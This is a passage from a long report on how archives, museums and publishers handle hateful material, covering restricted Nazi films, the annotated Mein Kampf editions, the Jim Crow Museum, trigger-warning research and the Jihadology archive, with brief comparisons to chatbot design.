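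The Israeli historian Moshe Zimmermann would make all the films freely accessible, including *Jud Süß*. He argues that if someone wants to see it today, the mistake lies in that person's upbringing, not in showing the film. Siegmayer agrees with the argument but still wouldn't release the films.

### Pirated copies, subtler films and expiring rights

Most critics begin by pointing out that the films are available online. Behn found many of the restricted films on YouTube, in terrible quality and with subtitles from dubious sources, and Hoppe mentions illegal online sellers who charge high prices for them. Behn thinks the rule is therefore pointless, and that prohibition gives tedious films an aura of evil. In Moeller's documentary, a neo-Nazi says that his group shows *The Eternal Jew* to recruit people, but that it hardly helps because even sympathisers can't take its exaggerations seriously.

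Siegmayer replies that the online copies are illegal and that the foundation is responsible for what it releases itself. That is a fair view of its responsibility, but the version without commentary remains the easiest to find. Szebedits had already conceded in 2016 that the old reason for refusing television was "outdated". At the time, the foundation was considering a DVD edition and television broadcasts with the same kind of commentary as in cinemas.

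When a film is freely available, there is therefore less reason to lock it up and more need to explain it, since people will see it anyway. Moeller takes this view, and would release the films one at a time on DVD with historical material, much as historians did with *Mein Kampf*. He would start with *Ich klage an* (1941), which makes a case for euthanasia, and dreads seeing the films sold at petrol stations for €5.99. AI companies face a similar decision about hateful texts already on the web. If a chatbot refuses to discuss one, the user can still read it there without any explanation.

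A second objection is that the list restricts the wrong films. Szebedits says that Nazi entertainment films, most of which stayed accessible, were far more numerous and often more effective because they were subtler. According to Moeller, Gestapo informers reported that wartime audiences saw through crude propaganda such as the anti-British *Ohm Krüger* (1941). *Der alte und der junge König* (1935), a film about the Prussian royal family, is no longer restricted, though Behn sees leader worship in every frame. When the Zeughauskino in Berlin showed it, more than twice as many people wanted to see it as there were seats.

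The list is a bad ranking of how well films persuade. It is easier to defend as a list of films that degrade people, whether or not anyone believes them. Moeller hesitated to include the rat scene from *The Eternal Jew* in his own documentary, and filmed it off a computer screen to lower the picture quality. "No analysis justifies repeating such images", he said, especially while Holocaust survivors are alive.

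The film portal with the *Hitlerjunge Quex* clip has a lighter method that also covers the subtle films. According to its *Note on the Documentation of National-Socialist Period Films*, the portal puts the same label on every German film that premiered between 1933 and 1945, even *Viktor und Viktoria* (1933), a comedy in the spirit of the Weimar Republic. The label is a reminder that the state controlled film production and film reviews. It can't cover what is wrong with a particular film, which is left to the speaker to explain.

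Copyright is the weakest part of the arrangement. In Germany it protects a film for 70 years after the death of the last survivor among the director, the writers and the composer. Harlan died in 1964, so *Jud Süß* stays protected until at least the end of 2034. Once the copyright expires, the foundation will lose the power to set conditions for anyone who has a copy. Hoppe found that the rights to many films from the old banned lists are already unclear.

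The criminal law on incitement would still apply, and its social adequacy clause would still exempt teaching and research. The Film Board and the other two public funders of film digitisation will pay for a film with unlawful content only if an expert panel confirms its special historical value. Anyone planning an annotated DVD or broadcast must also explain in a separate application how they will provide the commentary. But these conditions apply only to people who take the money, so a publisher with an old print could ignore them.

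### What is known about audiences

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. Moeller says that almost everyone in his audiences favoured release beforehand, and that two thirds had changed their minds by the end. This is a director's account of his own documentary, and it concerns opinions about the rule, not how a speaker affects someone watching *Jud Süß*. Kürten suggested to Siegmayer that older visitors welcome the commentary while younger ones find it unnecessary. Siegmayer found this understandable but could say little from experience.

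*Screening Propaganda* (Sattelmacher, 2023) provides a better record of an explanation going wrong. It examines a 20-minute film of a seminar in Tübingen in December 1970, in which the political scientist Theodor Eschenburg showed about eight students speeches from 1930 to 1933, including one by Hitler, and discussed them. The organisers hoped that the recording would teach future historians how to analyse propaganda.

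The students look bored, and several keep checking their watches. Eschenburg says that Hitler's speeches never impressed him, and that he clapped along at one only because the crowd would otherwise have torn him to pieces. No student questions this. By the end he is imitating Goebbels's voice and gestures, and he calls Goebbels's introduction of Hitler "a rare rhetorical masterpiece". The film stops there, without further discussion. From 2011, the historian Rainer Eisfeld revealed that Eschenburg had taken part in expropriating Jewish merchants.

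These were newsreel speeches, not restricted films, but the format was much the same, and an expert's presence did not guarantee critical distance. Television commentary has failed in a similar way. In *Through the Nazi Lens*, the historian Hoyer (2026) recalls growing up with German documentaries that laid dramatic narration over the regime's own footage. Hoyer writes that many viewers came away with a picture of marching columns and discipline close to the one the Nazis had wanted to project.

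None of these accounts compares viewers who had a speaker with viewers who didn't, so they provide no controlled evidence that the introduction and discussion work. The rule makes such a comparison awkward, because half the participants would have to watch the film in a way the foundation forbids. In a related complaint about people who say the films' power is overrated, Hoppe says that audiences have had few chances to see them with proper framing and judge for themselves.

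### Research and policy since 2025

In spring 2025 the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich (IfZ) began a research project called SCREENS with a partner institute in Leipzig. The Murnau Foundation is providing films and documents. According to IfZ's *Screening National Socialism*, the project leader, Johannes Hürter, is studying all 44 restricted films, including many that historians have largely ignored. He is asking what they are about, who made them, how people received them before and after 1945, and how to deal with the list of restricted films in future. He is also examining films that the Nazi censors themselves banned. In October 2025 *Jud Süß* was on the programme at LMU Munich, followed by a discussion.

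More people now have a say, too. The federal culture commissioner and the Federal Agency for Civic Education have both held talks on the films, with the central councils representing Jews and Sinti and Roma in Germany taking part. In 2025 the agency published Rother's book with accompanying digital material. The book grew partly out of discussions about a critical edition of Nazi films and covers four of them, including *Hitlerjunge Quex*. In the preface, Wohl von Haselberg judges that the dangers of releasing such films with critical commentary are manageable.

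The foundation does not appear to have changed its policy. The Friedrich-Wilhelm-Murnau-Stiftung's *Kinoprogramm 4.2026* (2026) still lists accompanying texts, expert introductions and discussions as the ways it gives films context in the cinema.

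## The annotated edition of Mein Kampf

Felix Moeller suggested releasing Nazi films one at a time with historical material, and gave as an example the edition of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* that the Institute for Contemporary History in Munich published in January 2016. Cinemagoers can leave before the discussion of a film starts, but the Munich editors printed their explanations on the same pages as Hitler's text, so that anyone reading it would at least see them.

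### Seventy years of copyright

Hitler wrote much of the first volume of *Mein Kampf* in prison after his failed coup of 1923, and finished the second in 1926. By 1945 the book had sold 12 million copies, according to IfZ's *Hitler, Mein Kampf. A critical edition*. After the war the American occupiers transferred the assets and copyrights of the Nazi party's publisher to Bavaria, and the state's finance ministry used the book's copyright to prevent reprints. The copyright expired on 31 December 2015, 70 years after Hitler's death, just as the Murnau Foundation's control over *Jud Süß* will end in the 2030s.

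Bavaria never banned the book itself. People could own and sell old copies and read them in larger libraries, and the text was online. *Hitler, Mein Kampf* (Gestrich and Schaich, 2017) collects thirteen texts from the dispute over the edition. In one, the historian Wolfgang Schieder mentions using his own copy of *Mein Kampf* for university teaching.

In 2012 the Bavarian government promised the institute about €500,000 for an edition with a commentary. Charlotte Knobloch, the leader of Munich's Jewish community and a Holocaust survivor, persuaded Horst Seehofer, the state premier, to reconsider while they were in Israel, and Bavaria withdrew the money. The institute carried on with its own and other funds, and published the book itself to keep commercial publishers from exploiting it.

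The institute had already published Hitler's wartime table talk in 1951, edited by the historian Gerhard Ritter, who left out any commentary. The federal government tried to stop publication, and Ritter had to leave the institute's advisory board. Hannah Arendt complained in a review that Hitler had been allowed to speak "freely and without contradiction".

### One double page

The edition has two volumes and more than 3,500 notes. The IfZ's own publication list, *Individual Publications*, gives 1,966 pages, though some reviewers give 1,948. The set weighs over five kilos and cost €59. Mund (2016), in *Demystifying "Mein Kampf"*, contrasts the edition's plain grey covers with the brick-red ones of the original.

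On any double page, Hitler's text is on the right, in its original page layout, with small differences between printings noted in the margin. The editors' notes fill the left-hand page and continue under the text on the right. These are the main things they do:

- **Trace sources.** Hitler presents his political awakening as a conflict with his father. The editors show that he modelled this on the autobiographical writings of the composer Richard Wagner.
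- **Correct falsehoods.** Hitler dates his move from Vienna to Munich a year too early. The editors explain that he was hiding the fact that he had stayed in Vienna until he turned 24, in April 1913, and received his father's inheritance.
- **Show consequences.** Hitler wants to stop people he calls defective from having children. The editors connect this with the forced sterilisation law of 1933.

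Editors of historical documents don't usually trace a text's consequences this far. In this edition, doing so matters most for a passage about the First World War. Hitler claims that the deaths of millions of German soldiers would not have been in vain if twelve or fifteen thousand Jews had been exposed to poison gas. People often quote this passage as an announcement of the Holocaust.

According to Wolfgang Benz, a historian of antisemitism, the editors use the note to give other examples of violent anti-Jewish rhetoric and to report how Heinrich Himmler, later head of the SS, reacted to the passage. They then explain that no plan to exterminate the Jews existed in the mid-1920s, that the Nazi government at first aimed to exclude and expel them, and that the intention to murder them all developed after the occupation of Poland. They end with the stages of the genocide and the number of victims.

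Benz had trouble finding the passage through the index, which listed it under "Jews". The entry for "poison gas" led to chemical weapons in the First World War, and the entry for "antisemitism" referred back to itself.

Andreas Wirsching, the institute's director, promised that readers would not be able to read a single page without noticing the commentary. Schieder disagrees, because Hitler's text keeps its original layout and a sympathiser can read the right-hand pages as if they were an old copy. He also found at least fifty left-hand pages with three notes or fewer, and at least ten with none. He would have broken up the original pages. He is right that a determined reader can ignore the notes, but a curious teenager who opens the book would find it hard to miss that historians dispute what Hitler wrote.

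### The argument over the notes

Jewish leaders disagreed about the project. Germany's Central Council of Jews expected it to "demystify" the text, while Knobloch said *Mein Kampf* did not belong in the classroom. Ronald Lauder, president of the World Jewish Congress, wanted it "left in the poison cabinet of history", according to JTA's *German scholars make their best-selling annotated version of Hitler’s ‘Mein Kampf’ available*.

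Germany's education minister, Johanna Wanka, and Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw both supported the edition. Kershaw argued at the launch that censorship only helps to create a negative myth, as The Durango Herald reported. The historian Neil Gregor also saw a legal advantage, because a scholarly edition makes it harder for a far-right publisher to claim to be reprinting the plain text for study. Study is one of the purposes the social adequacy clause protects.

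Jeremy Adler, a literary scholar in London whose father survived Theresienstadt and Auschwitz, published the best-known objection the day before the book came out. He had not seen the edition, and his argument did not depend on the quality of its notes. He wrote that scholars make critical editions to preserve a text and serve its author's intentions, and reserve them for works such as Homer and the Bible, so giving *Mein Kampf* a critical edition makes it a classic. He also argued that editors who try to turn readers against the text become polemicists and lose their independence as scholars. Adler was also offended that the pages resembled those of the Talmud, with commentary arranged around a central text.

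The editors called their work an "edition with a point of view" and argued that recording every small change to the wording works against the sacred aura that Nazi propaganda gave the book. Hartmann, who headed the project, conceded in *Statement Dr. Christian Hartmann* that it was hardly comparable with other historical editions, because the book was and is a symbol. Wirsching accused Adler of restoring the myth of a book that had to be locked away.

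Adler's first argument depends on a narrow idea of what editions are for. Historians also edit documents as evidence, whatever they think of the people who wrote them, and the institute had already published Hitler's speeches and Goebbels's diaries. Adler's second article, a year later, is harder to answer because it deals with particular notes. In a note meant to define Jewishness, he counted 44 lines of antisemitic quotations and no rebuttal.

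The Israeli historian Moshe Zimmermann would make all the restricted Nazi films freely accessible, but he thought it would have been better not to produce this edition. He found the same fault in it as Adler. Hitler claims, for example, that Jews pretend to be a religious community when they are really a race. The editors begin their note with Jews who rejected the religious definition, some of whom even used the word "race", and mention only at the end that most Jews disagreed. Zimmermann feared that readers would conclude that Hitler had a point. He recalled the politician Helmut von Gerlach, who as a young man read a pamphlet against antisemitism and became convinced that the antisemites were right.

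Alan Steinweis, a historian of the Holocaust who sits on the institute's advisory board, replied that nobody can disprove a general expression of hatred, such as calling Jews the devil's chosen people. He trusted readers to recognise bigotry without a footnote. His reply is convincing for the insult about the devil, but less so for Hitler's claim about religion and race, which a newcomer to the subject might believe. If editors only list earlier writers who repeated a slander, they help historians trace where Hitler found it but may mislead newcomers, who need to know that it is false.

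More notes would not necessarily solve this. The historian Götz Aly complained that hundreds of the existing ones were useless. For example, where Hitler writes that few Jews lived in Linz, the editors give the number, 587, which only confirms his claim. Aly wanted a shorter, more readable version, with long extracts from the text, that would explain why so many Germans found Hitler attractive.

### Who bought it

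The institute planned to print 4,000 copies but received 15,000 advance orders. By January 2017 it had sold 85,000, according to DW's *Hitler's 'Mein Kampf' becomes best-seller in Germany* (2017). An eighth printing was on sale by April 2018.

The institute said its data showed that the buyers were mainly teachers and people interested in history, not right-wing radicals. Smithsonian Magazine's *Germany’s Controversial New Version of ‘Mein Kampf’ Is Now a Bestseller* reports that the institute also acknowledged it could not know exactly who they were. Its claim about the buyers is plausible, since a neo-Nazi could download the plain text for free, but it comes from the edition's publisher. The institute also held presentations and debates in Germany and other European cities and concluded from them that the edition had not promoted Hitler's ideology.

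Sales figures and public debates don't show how the notes affect readers' opinions. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who read a passage with its notes and people who read it without them, and nobody in the dispute cited such a study. Gestrich and Schaich also found very little research on whether today's neo-Nazis read *Mein Kampf*.

Bavaria stopped funding the edition, but the state's civic education agency, the Bayerische Landeszentrale für politische Bildungsarbeit, later based a booklet for teachers on it.

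In July 2022 the institute put the whole edition online, free and searchable. IfZ's *Digital Contemporary History* explains that it did so because versions from dubious sources were already circulating on the internet, and readers needed a scholarly one that was just as easy to access. The high price and weight of the printed volumes were no longer a barrier.

### The French edition

Adler had praised the plans for a French edition. It had an independent publisher (Fayard), a respected translator (Olivier Mannoni) and an international advisory board. Its opponents included the left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon.

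Fayard published the French edition in June 2021 as *Historiciser le mal* ("Historicising Evil"), with *Mein Kampf* only in the subtitle. The plain white cover had no picture of Hitler. The book cost €100, and bookshops sold it only to order, so customers would not come across it on display. Fayard promised the proceeds to the Auschwitz-Birkenau Foundation and offered free copies to public libraries.

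The French and German teams both surrounded Hitler's text with commentary, but Fayard did much more to control how people came across the book. Customers have to make the effort to ask a bookseller to order a copy. This is a much lighter control than the form at Würzburg's library, because customers don't have to explain why they want the book. Students who can't afford a copy can use the free ones in libraries.

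### Notes that come off

In January 2009, seven years before the Munich edition, the British publisher Peter McGee began selling a weekly called *Zeitungszeugen* ("Newspaper Witnesses") at German newsstands. Each issue contained facsimiles of newspapers from the Nazi period, including Nazi papers such as *Der Angriff* and the *Völkischer Beobachter*. Historians explained them on a separate sheet wrapped around the facsimiles, so a buyer could throw the sheet away and keep a copy of a Nazi newspaper without the commentary.

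The Bavarian finance ministry objected that neo-Nazis could misuse the reprints, and claimed the copyright on them too. Police seized copies of the second issue. In March 2009 a Munich court allowed McGee to reprint newspapers from before 1939, because their copyright had expired, but not later ones. In 2012 he planned to sell extracts from *Mein Kampf* with a commentary, but the Munich courts stopped him because Hitler's copyright had almost four years left. McGee put the booklet on sale with Hitler's words blurred.

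Copyright law thus allowed publishers to issue whole Nazi newspapers with a loose sheet of explanation, but blocked annotated extracts from a book that anyone could find online. The outcome depended on copyright dates, not on how well the commentary was attached to the text.

How firmly the context is attached to the text matters a great deal to anyone worried about misuse. Context is detachable if a reader can remove it and still have the complete original, as with the newspaper sheet or a spoken introduction to a film, and inseparable if removing it means damaging or rewriting the text. The Munich pages fall in between, because someone who wanted a clean copy would have to crop the notes from every page, which is tedious but possible. Adler expected extremists to circulate the worst passages online anyway.

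A chatbot's answer can be arranged in any of these ways. If the model translates the 1938 *Stürmer* article and puts a historical note at the top, the user can quickly delete the note. Notes between the paragraphs take longer to remove. If the model instead writes a summary that attributes and corrects each slander in the same sentence, the user would have to rewrite the whole text to get a usable leaflet, but a historian who needs the exact wording could not use the summary.

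## Racist objects and open collections in museums and archives

Anyone can visit the Jim Crow Museum at Ferris State University in Michigan and see thousands of objects that companies made to ridicule Black Americans. Jim Crow was the racial caste system that operated mainly in the southern and border states of the US from 1877 to the mid-1960s. The collection includes ashtrays, fishing lures, detergent boxes and children's games with caricatures of Black people on them, which the museum displays so that it can explain them.

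### From a basement to a museum

David Pilgrim, the sociologist who founded the museum, recalls in *The Garbage Man* (2005) that he bought his first racist object in Alabama when he was about 12. It was probably a salt shaker shaped like a "mammy", a caricature of a Black woman as a contented servant, and he smashed it on the ground. He kept the later ones. By 1990 he had more than 1,000 and was taking some to talks at high schools, where many students, Black and white, thought he was exaggerating how bad segregation had been. He later gave the whole collection to Ferris State on condition that the university display and preserve it. He was relieved to get it out of his house, where his young children had been playing with the racist target games.

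The Jim Crow Museum was originally a single small room. A trained guide accompanied every tour, and staff rarely let children in. In 2012 the museum moved to a larger space under the university library, where visitors could also go round without a guide. Admission was free. According to the museum's *Location & Hours*, children under 12 had to come with an adult, and guided student tours started at ninth grade, when pupils are about 14. Visitors could not take photographs, although staff could make exceptions for scholars who arranged it in advance and for journalists with press credentials.

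So even this open museum had a form of tiered access, since visitors needed a researcher credential to copy the objects but not to look at them. The photography ban may have helped stop people from leaving with a close-up of a caricature and no label. It could not keep the images secret, because the museum also has a virtual tour.

### How the museum explains an object

In *At the Jim Crow Museum, We Use Racist Objects*, Pilgrim (2020) recalls a college teacher who put a chauffeur's hat on a desk and asked the class what it had to do with Jim Crow. The students could see that driving was one of the few jobs open to Black people. The teacher was thinking of Black professionals in rural Texas in the 1940s, who might wear such a hat when driving a new car they had bought, so that white people would assume it belonged to an employer. Pilgrim tells the story to show how much an object can teach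 once somebody explains it. The hat itself is not racist, and a museum visitor who saw it without a label would learn nothing about segregation.

Most of the museum's objects are openly insulting, but they need explaining too. The library site had a recreated kitchen full of branded goods, including boxes of Aunt Jemima pancake mix, which had a smiling Black cook on the front for more than a century. Some visitors remembered family breakfasts, while others saw a relic of slavery. A replica of a lynching tree stood near the middle of the museum, so visitors encountered both the pancake boxes and the violence of lynching. Near the kitchen, the museum also displayed a rebuttal, Jon Lockard's 1967 painting *No More*, in which the woman on the Aunt Jemima box looks stern and punches through the packaging.

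In the written panels of *Overcoming Hateful Things*, the travelling version of the Jim Crow Museum's exhibition, the curators call the objects propaganda and "evidence of a system called Jim Crow." This gives visitors an interpretation before they have formed their own. Pilgrim also planned to hang large photographs next to the caricatures, showing Black people eating, walking and studying. These would remind visitors that the caricatures are distortions, even if they didn't read the panels.

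Guides work the other way round and start with questions. Pilgrim adapted a method called Visual Thinking Strategies, in which a teacher asks a small group what they see, repeats each answer back and asks what makes them say that. He describes using it in the Jim Crow Museum's *Objects of Intolerance Can Be Used to Teach Tolerance* (2007):

1. He holds up a matchbook with a grotesque drawing of a Black child and asks what people see.
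2. Somebody says "a cute little boy". Pilgrim wants to start lecturing at this point, but has learned to wait.
3. He asks where that impression comes from, what the picture reminds people of and whether someone else might see it differently. Other visitors often do the challenging for him.
4. Then, by his own account, he usually "bursts" and lectures anyway.

A colleague, the archaeologist Tamsey Andrews, had suggested the method because she thought the museum should treat its objects as value-neutral art. Pilgrim adopted the method but rejected her reason, arguing that if every interpretation were equally valid, he would have to accept a racist's reading of a lynching postcard. A guide can let people speak freely and still think some of them are wrong. Rösch similarly argues that libraries can be neutral between parties without being neutral about human dignity.

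### The case for showing them, and the critics

Pilgrim mainly argues that people cannot understand segregation as an abstraction and have to see how ordinary the insults were. Hiding the objects would not remove them from circulation, since he found that practically everything in the museum was also for sale online, along with cheap reproductions. People also still make new racist objects. When Antiques and The Arts Weekly interviewed Pilgrim in about 2023, the museum had more than a thousand objects from the previous decade. He mentioned a shooting target depicting Trayvon Martin, the Black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer killed in Florida in 2012.

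Pilgrim does not think that good intentions make racist objects harmless. The maker of Ghettopoly, a 2003 board game with crack houses instead of hotels, defended it as satire of American racism. Pilgrim argued that "when satire does not work, it promotes the thing satirized". A museum display could likewise promote racism if visitors missed the explanation.

Showing the objects can also hurt people. Pilgrim recalls leading a class through the collection in the early years, when he was angry and went further than he had intended. Afterwards a young Black woman sat stunned in front of a picture of four naked children captioned "Alligator Bait". A white man in tears asked Pilgrim to forgive him. Pilgrim treats the apology as a turning point in his life, but the story doesn't show what the young woman gained from the visit. Staff feel the strain too. The collections manager, Tiedt (2021), dislikes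 handling the objects "with tender care" knowing what people used them for, but does it so that others can learn from them.

Some of the most useful criticism of the Jim Crow Museum has come from people who share its aims. In *Why Focus on the Negative?* (Jim Crow Museum, 2007), a correspondent complained that a room full of caricatures implies that Black people were passive victims. Pilgrim agreed that they were not, and promised to show their achievements once the museum had more space. In 2011 a man from Detroit objected to the museum's motto about teaching tolerance because he wanted people to accept him rather than tolerate him. Pilgrim replied sympathetically and acknowledged that others had said the same (Jim Crow Museum, 2011).

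The museum has since changed in response to the first complaint. The library site closed in November 2025, and a new 26,000-square-foot building opened at the campus entrance around 1 October 2026. It houses more than 30,000 objects, up from about 20,000 at the start of 2023. WBRN's *Ferris' Jim Crow Museum announces fall grand opening date* quotes Pilgrim saying in a promotional video that the new approach was to "not focus so much on the hateful objects" and to concentrate on people who pushed back against them. The travelling exhibition left Michigan for the first time in May 2025, for Memphis. It is in Albuquerque until April 2027, and the City of Albuquerque's *Overcoming Hateful Things* advertises 151 objects and images in historical context.

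Conservative critics have a different complaint. LaChance (2026), in *Ferris State U. Spends $22 Million to Open ‘Racist Imagery’ Museum*, called the new building an expensive attempt at "virtue signaling" and asked whether it was necessary. Whether it is worth $22 million depends partly on what visitors take away, and there is little evidence on that. Pilgrim says the museum works, citing the deep and honest discussions he has witnessed there. But Tomczuk (2018), in *From exhibit to action*, a thesis on museums that hope to inspire social action, noted that researchers had not demonstrated a link between visitors' experience in the gallery and their actions afterwards. Honest discussion may be a good enough reason to run a museum, though it achieves less than preventing racism would.

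### Nazi propaganda for anyone who asks

American archives often give readers Nazi propaganda with much less explanation than this. The University at Albany, a state university in New York, holds one such collection. The catalogue record, M.E. Grenander Department of Special Collections and Archives' *Nazi propaganda, 1941-1944*, describes access as unrestricted and says anyone is welcome to visit. Staff recommend an appointment, but only so that the boxes are ready. The record makes readers responsible only for obeying copyright law.

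The Hoover Institution at Stanford University is open to the public by reservation. Its holdings include original diaries by Joseph Goebbels and Heinrich Himmler, records of the Nazi propaganda ministry and the files of a government agency that produced anti-communist and antisemitic propaganda. The institution offers no special justification for letting people see this material. American archivists treat access as the default and expect restrictions to be justified, and the Society of American Archivists, in its ethics code, asks members to promote open access where possible. At Würzburg, by contrast, readers have to declare a scholarly or teaching purpose.

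Calvin University's German Propaganda Archive goes further, because people can read it at home and in English. Randall Bytwerk, the Calvin professor who built it, translated speeches, articles and pamphlets and put them online to help people understand the totalitarian systems of the twentieth century from their own material. He also helps readers get access to the originals, noting in the archive's *Tips for Visitors to German Archives and Libraries* that the national library in Leipzig issued a card immediately, while the Bavarian State Library could take several days.

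Bytwerk's archive is the closest human equivalent to what the historian with the 1938 *Stürmer* article wants from a chatbot. The important difference is that Bytwerk chose which texts to translate and could write an introduction to each one, whereas a chatbot's user chooses the text.

### What American speech law contributes

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing people for hateful opinions as such. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. It held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. An old newspaper in an archive does not meet this test. American librarians therefore face no equivalent of the German incitement law and need no social adequacy clause to protect them.

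An earlier case, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), concerned something very like a purpose declaration. Under a 1962 federal law, the post office held back certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist political propaganda, and delivered it only if the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Supreme Court struck the law down because many people would be afraid to put such a request on record with the government. The same worry applies to a form that links a reader's name to a Nazi book, although the case itself was about mail rather than reading rooms. Archives can still ask for identification to prevent theft.

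The law only partly explains why these collections are open. The First Amendment binds public bodies such as Albany and Ferris State, but Stanford and Calvin are private and have chosen not to lock their Nazi material away, though they could. Like the private universities, AI companies are largely free under American law to choose whether a model translates the *Stürmer* article or refuses.

### Changing the catalogue and keeping the record

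In 1988 Pilgrim bought a framed magazine advertisement from an antique shop in Indiana. It showed a Black child drinking ink, above a caption with a racial slur. The sales clerk wrote "Black Print" on the receipt. Pilgrim told her to call it by its name if she was going to sell it, and she refused. Archivists face the same disagreement when they describe offensive material, because a polite title spares people the slur but also hides what the object is.

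Many archives now publish a harmful-content statement, a general notice that their collections and catalogues contain offensive material, with some explanation of why. The US National Archives put one on its website in 2021, warning readers that they might find racist, sexist or xenophobic views and graphic images of violence. It also explained that archivists often reuse the words of whoever created a record, which can preserve useful context along with that person's prejudices. It committed to revising harmful descriptions, work that archivists call reparative description.

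This work depends on knowing who wrote which words. Suppose a government photographer in 1942 captioned a picture of a Japanese American family on their way to a prison camp, and called them "evacuees". The archivist keeps the caption, perhaps in quotation marks and with a note, because it is part of the record and shows how the government described what it was doing. If an archivist in the 1970s repeated the word in a summary of the series, the summary is in the archive's own words, and a later archivist can rewrite it using the term "forced removal". In terms of the use–mention distinction, the archive stops using the euphemism but still mentions it when it quotes the caption.

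Careless revision can also damage a catalogue. Historians often search using the words of the period, and a collection becomes harder to find if those words disappear from its description. Later historians may want to study how archivists in the 1970s wrote. Both are reasons to keep the old wording searchable and to record what changed and when.

In September 2021, conservative news outlets complained that the National Archives had put a harmful-content warning on the Constitution. The Archives replied that the notice appeared throughout its online catalogue and was not tied to any specific record. That was a fair answer to the accusation, but it also meant that readers could not use the notice to tell a lynching photograph from a patent drawing.

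### What experiments on warnings have found

Supporters of content warnings believe the warnings let readers prepare for upsetting material or avoid it. Psychologists have tested this, usually by showing all participants the same upsetting text, picture or film but warning only some of them. In a 2020 experiment, Payton Jones, Benjamin Bellet and Richard McNally had 451 trauma survivors read passages from world literature, and randomly assigned some of them to get a warning first. The warnings did not help, even when a passage matched the reader's own trauma.

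Two of the three then worked with Victoria Bridgland of Flinders University in Australia to combine all the experiments they could find. Twelve research reports met their criteria. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*, reported these results:

| What the experiments measured | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|
| Distress while waiting for the material | Reliably higher |
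| Distress in response to the material | No effect |
| Avoiding the material | No effect, or more people looking in some circumstances |
| Learning from the material | No effect |

The third row is evidence against treating a warning as a mild form of restriction. The researchers suggested a "forbidden fruit" effect, in which the warning makes the material more tempting (Medical Xpress, 2023). Bridgland's later research is consistent with this. In a study published in 2025, 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week of the warnings they saw on social media. Nearly nine in ten of those who saw one went on to look at the content, mostly out of curiosity.

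Bridgland and colleagues advised against using warnings as a mental health tool, according to Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. A museum may still have reason to post one. The Jim Crow Museum's digital tour includes a notice that "this space may not be for everyone", and the few people who turn back may be glad of it. Warnings could also benefit some groups even with an average effect near zero. Bridgland has said she wants to study people with depression or eating disorders, since earlier studies concentrated on trauma.

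The experiments measured distress, avoidance and learning from the material. They did not test whether people believed a piece of propaganda less after someone had explained it, so they do not show that explanation fails. An explanation of the "Alligator Bait" picture would cover who sold such pictures, who bought them and how they made violence against Black children seem funny.

An experiment could separate the effects of warnings and explanations by showing four groups the same propaganda with a warning, an explanation, both or neither. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for explanation rests mostly on the judgement of people like Pilgrim. The case against relying on warnings is stronger. If an AI company has its model put "this text contains offensive content" above a translation of the *Stürmer* article, the line is unlikely to deter many readers or teach them anything about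 Julius Streicher.

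## Terrorist manifestos and recordings kept for researchers

Recent terrorist material is harder for archives to handle than *Der Stürmer*, which closed in 1945 and whose publisher the Allies hanged the following year. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State still have followers who want recruits to see their material. Many victims' families are also alive, and some have to live knowing that strangers can watch a relative's death. Some of the material also contains practical instructions alongside the hatred.

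Explanation is a weaker safeguard when the material contains instructions. The Munich editors could use a note to show that one of Hitler's claims was false, but bomb instructions work just as well with a note beside them. In July 2024 a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. He had twice downloaded an academic article containing the text of an al-Qaeda training manual, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement*. The journalist Gardham describes the article in The Spectator as a 2004 analysis by an American professor that quotes the manual at length. The public inquiry's most important conclusion was that agencies kept passing the risk to one another, and the article played at most a small part.

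Material doesn't necessarily become safer as it ages. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, left a long manifesto. New Zealand's censors took no action on it for years, partly to avoid drawing attention to it and partly because it had no significant link to their country. The Classification Office's *Oslo Manifesto Notice of Decision* (2021) explains that this changed after a royal commission on the 2019 Christchurch attack referred to the manifesto extensively. The manifesto was ten years old by then and had become more relevant. Whether people still act on a text is a better guide to its danger than its age, though it is much harder to find out.

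### Jihadology before and after the login

Aaron Zelin, a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, founded the website Jihadology as a personal project to collect the videos, magazines and statements of jihadist groups. Zelin's *The Case of Jihadology and the Securitization of Academia* (2021) describes it as the largest repository of jihadi content. Anyone can read the analysis on the site, but since April 2019 visitors have needed an account to see the most violent material.

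For years the whole collection was open, which its defenders thought worth the risk. In *Researching Jihadist Propaganda*, Winter (2019) acknowledged that extremists might misuse such sites but judged that the sites had "never been more important" because they opened the material to more researchers. Although watching the most violent items can be extremely distressing, Winter argued that researchers need to study them too because they reveal what drives terrorism and can contain useful intelligence.

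The British government wanted the site closed or locked. Zelin told the Financial Times that he had received multiple requests over two years to shut it down, according to The World's *British Parliament wants to shut down extremist content online* (2018). Officials cited studies that found almost all attack planners between 2012 and 2017 had downloaded, shared or consumed extremist media. That finding doesn't show how many people, including researchers, look at such media and never plan an attack.

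Better evidence came from Online Jihad, a blog that tracks jihadist activity online. Its *How Jihadist Groups exploit Western researchers to promote their theology* (2019) found that jihadist groups used Jihadology to share videos and documents, and recommended it to sympathisers because nobody removed the content. Historians want stable copies from an archive, and that stability also made Jihadology useful to the propagandists.

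Zelin kept the site open but locked part of it. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, rebuilt the website. An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, paid for the work, as GIFCT's *Launching an updated version of Jihadology* (2019) records. The site's own *Frequently Asked Questions* explain how access works:

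1. A visitor without an account sees only the title and date of a locked entry. Zelin can lock anything particularly sensitive, including material that shows or incites violence.
2. The visitor registers with an email address. The system automatically accepts addresses from certain institutions, such as those ending in .edu, .gov or .mil.
3. Anyone with a different address emails Zelin and gives a reason, and he can approve the account himself.
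4. Once logged in, the user sees a warning before sensitive content. Videos play on the site, behind the login.

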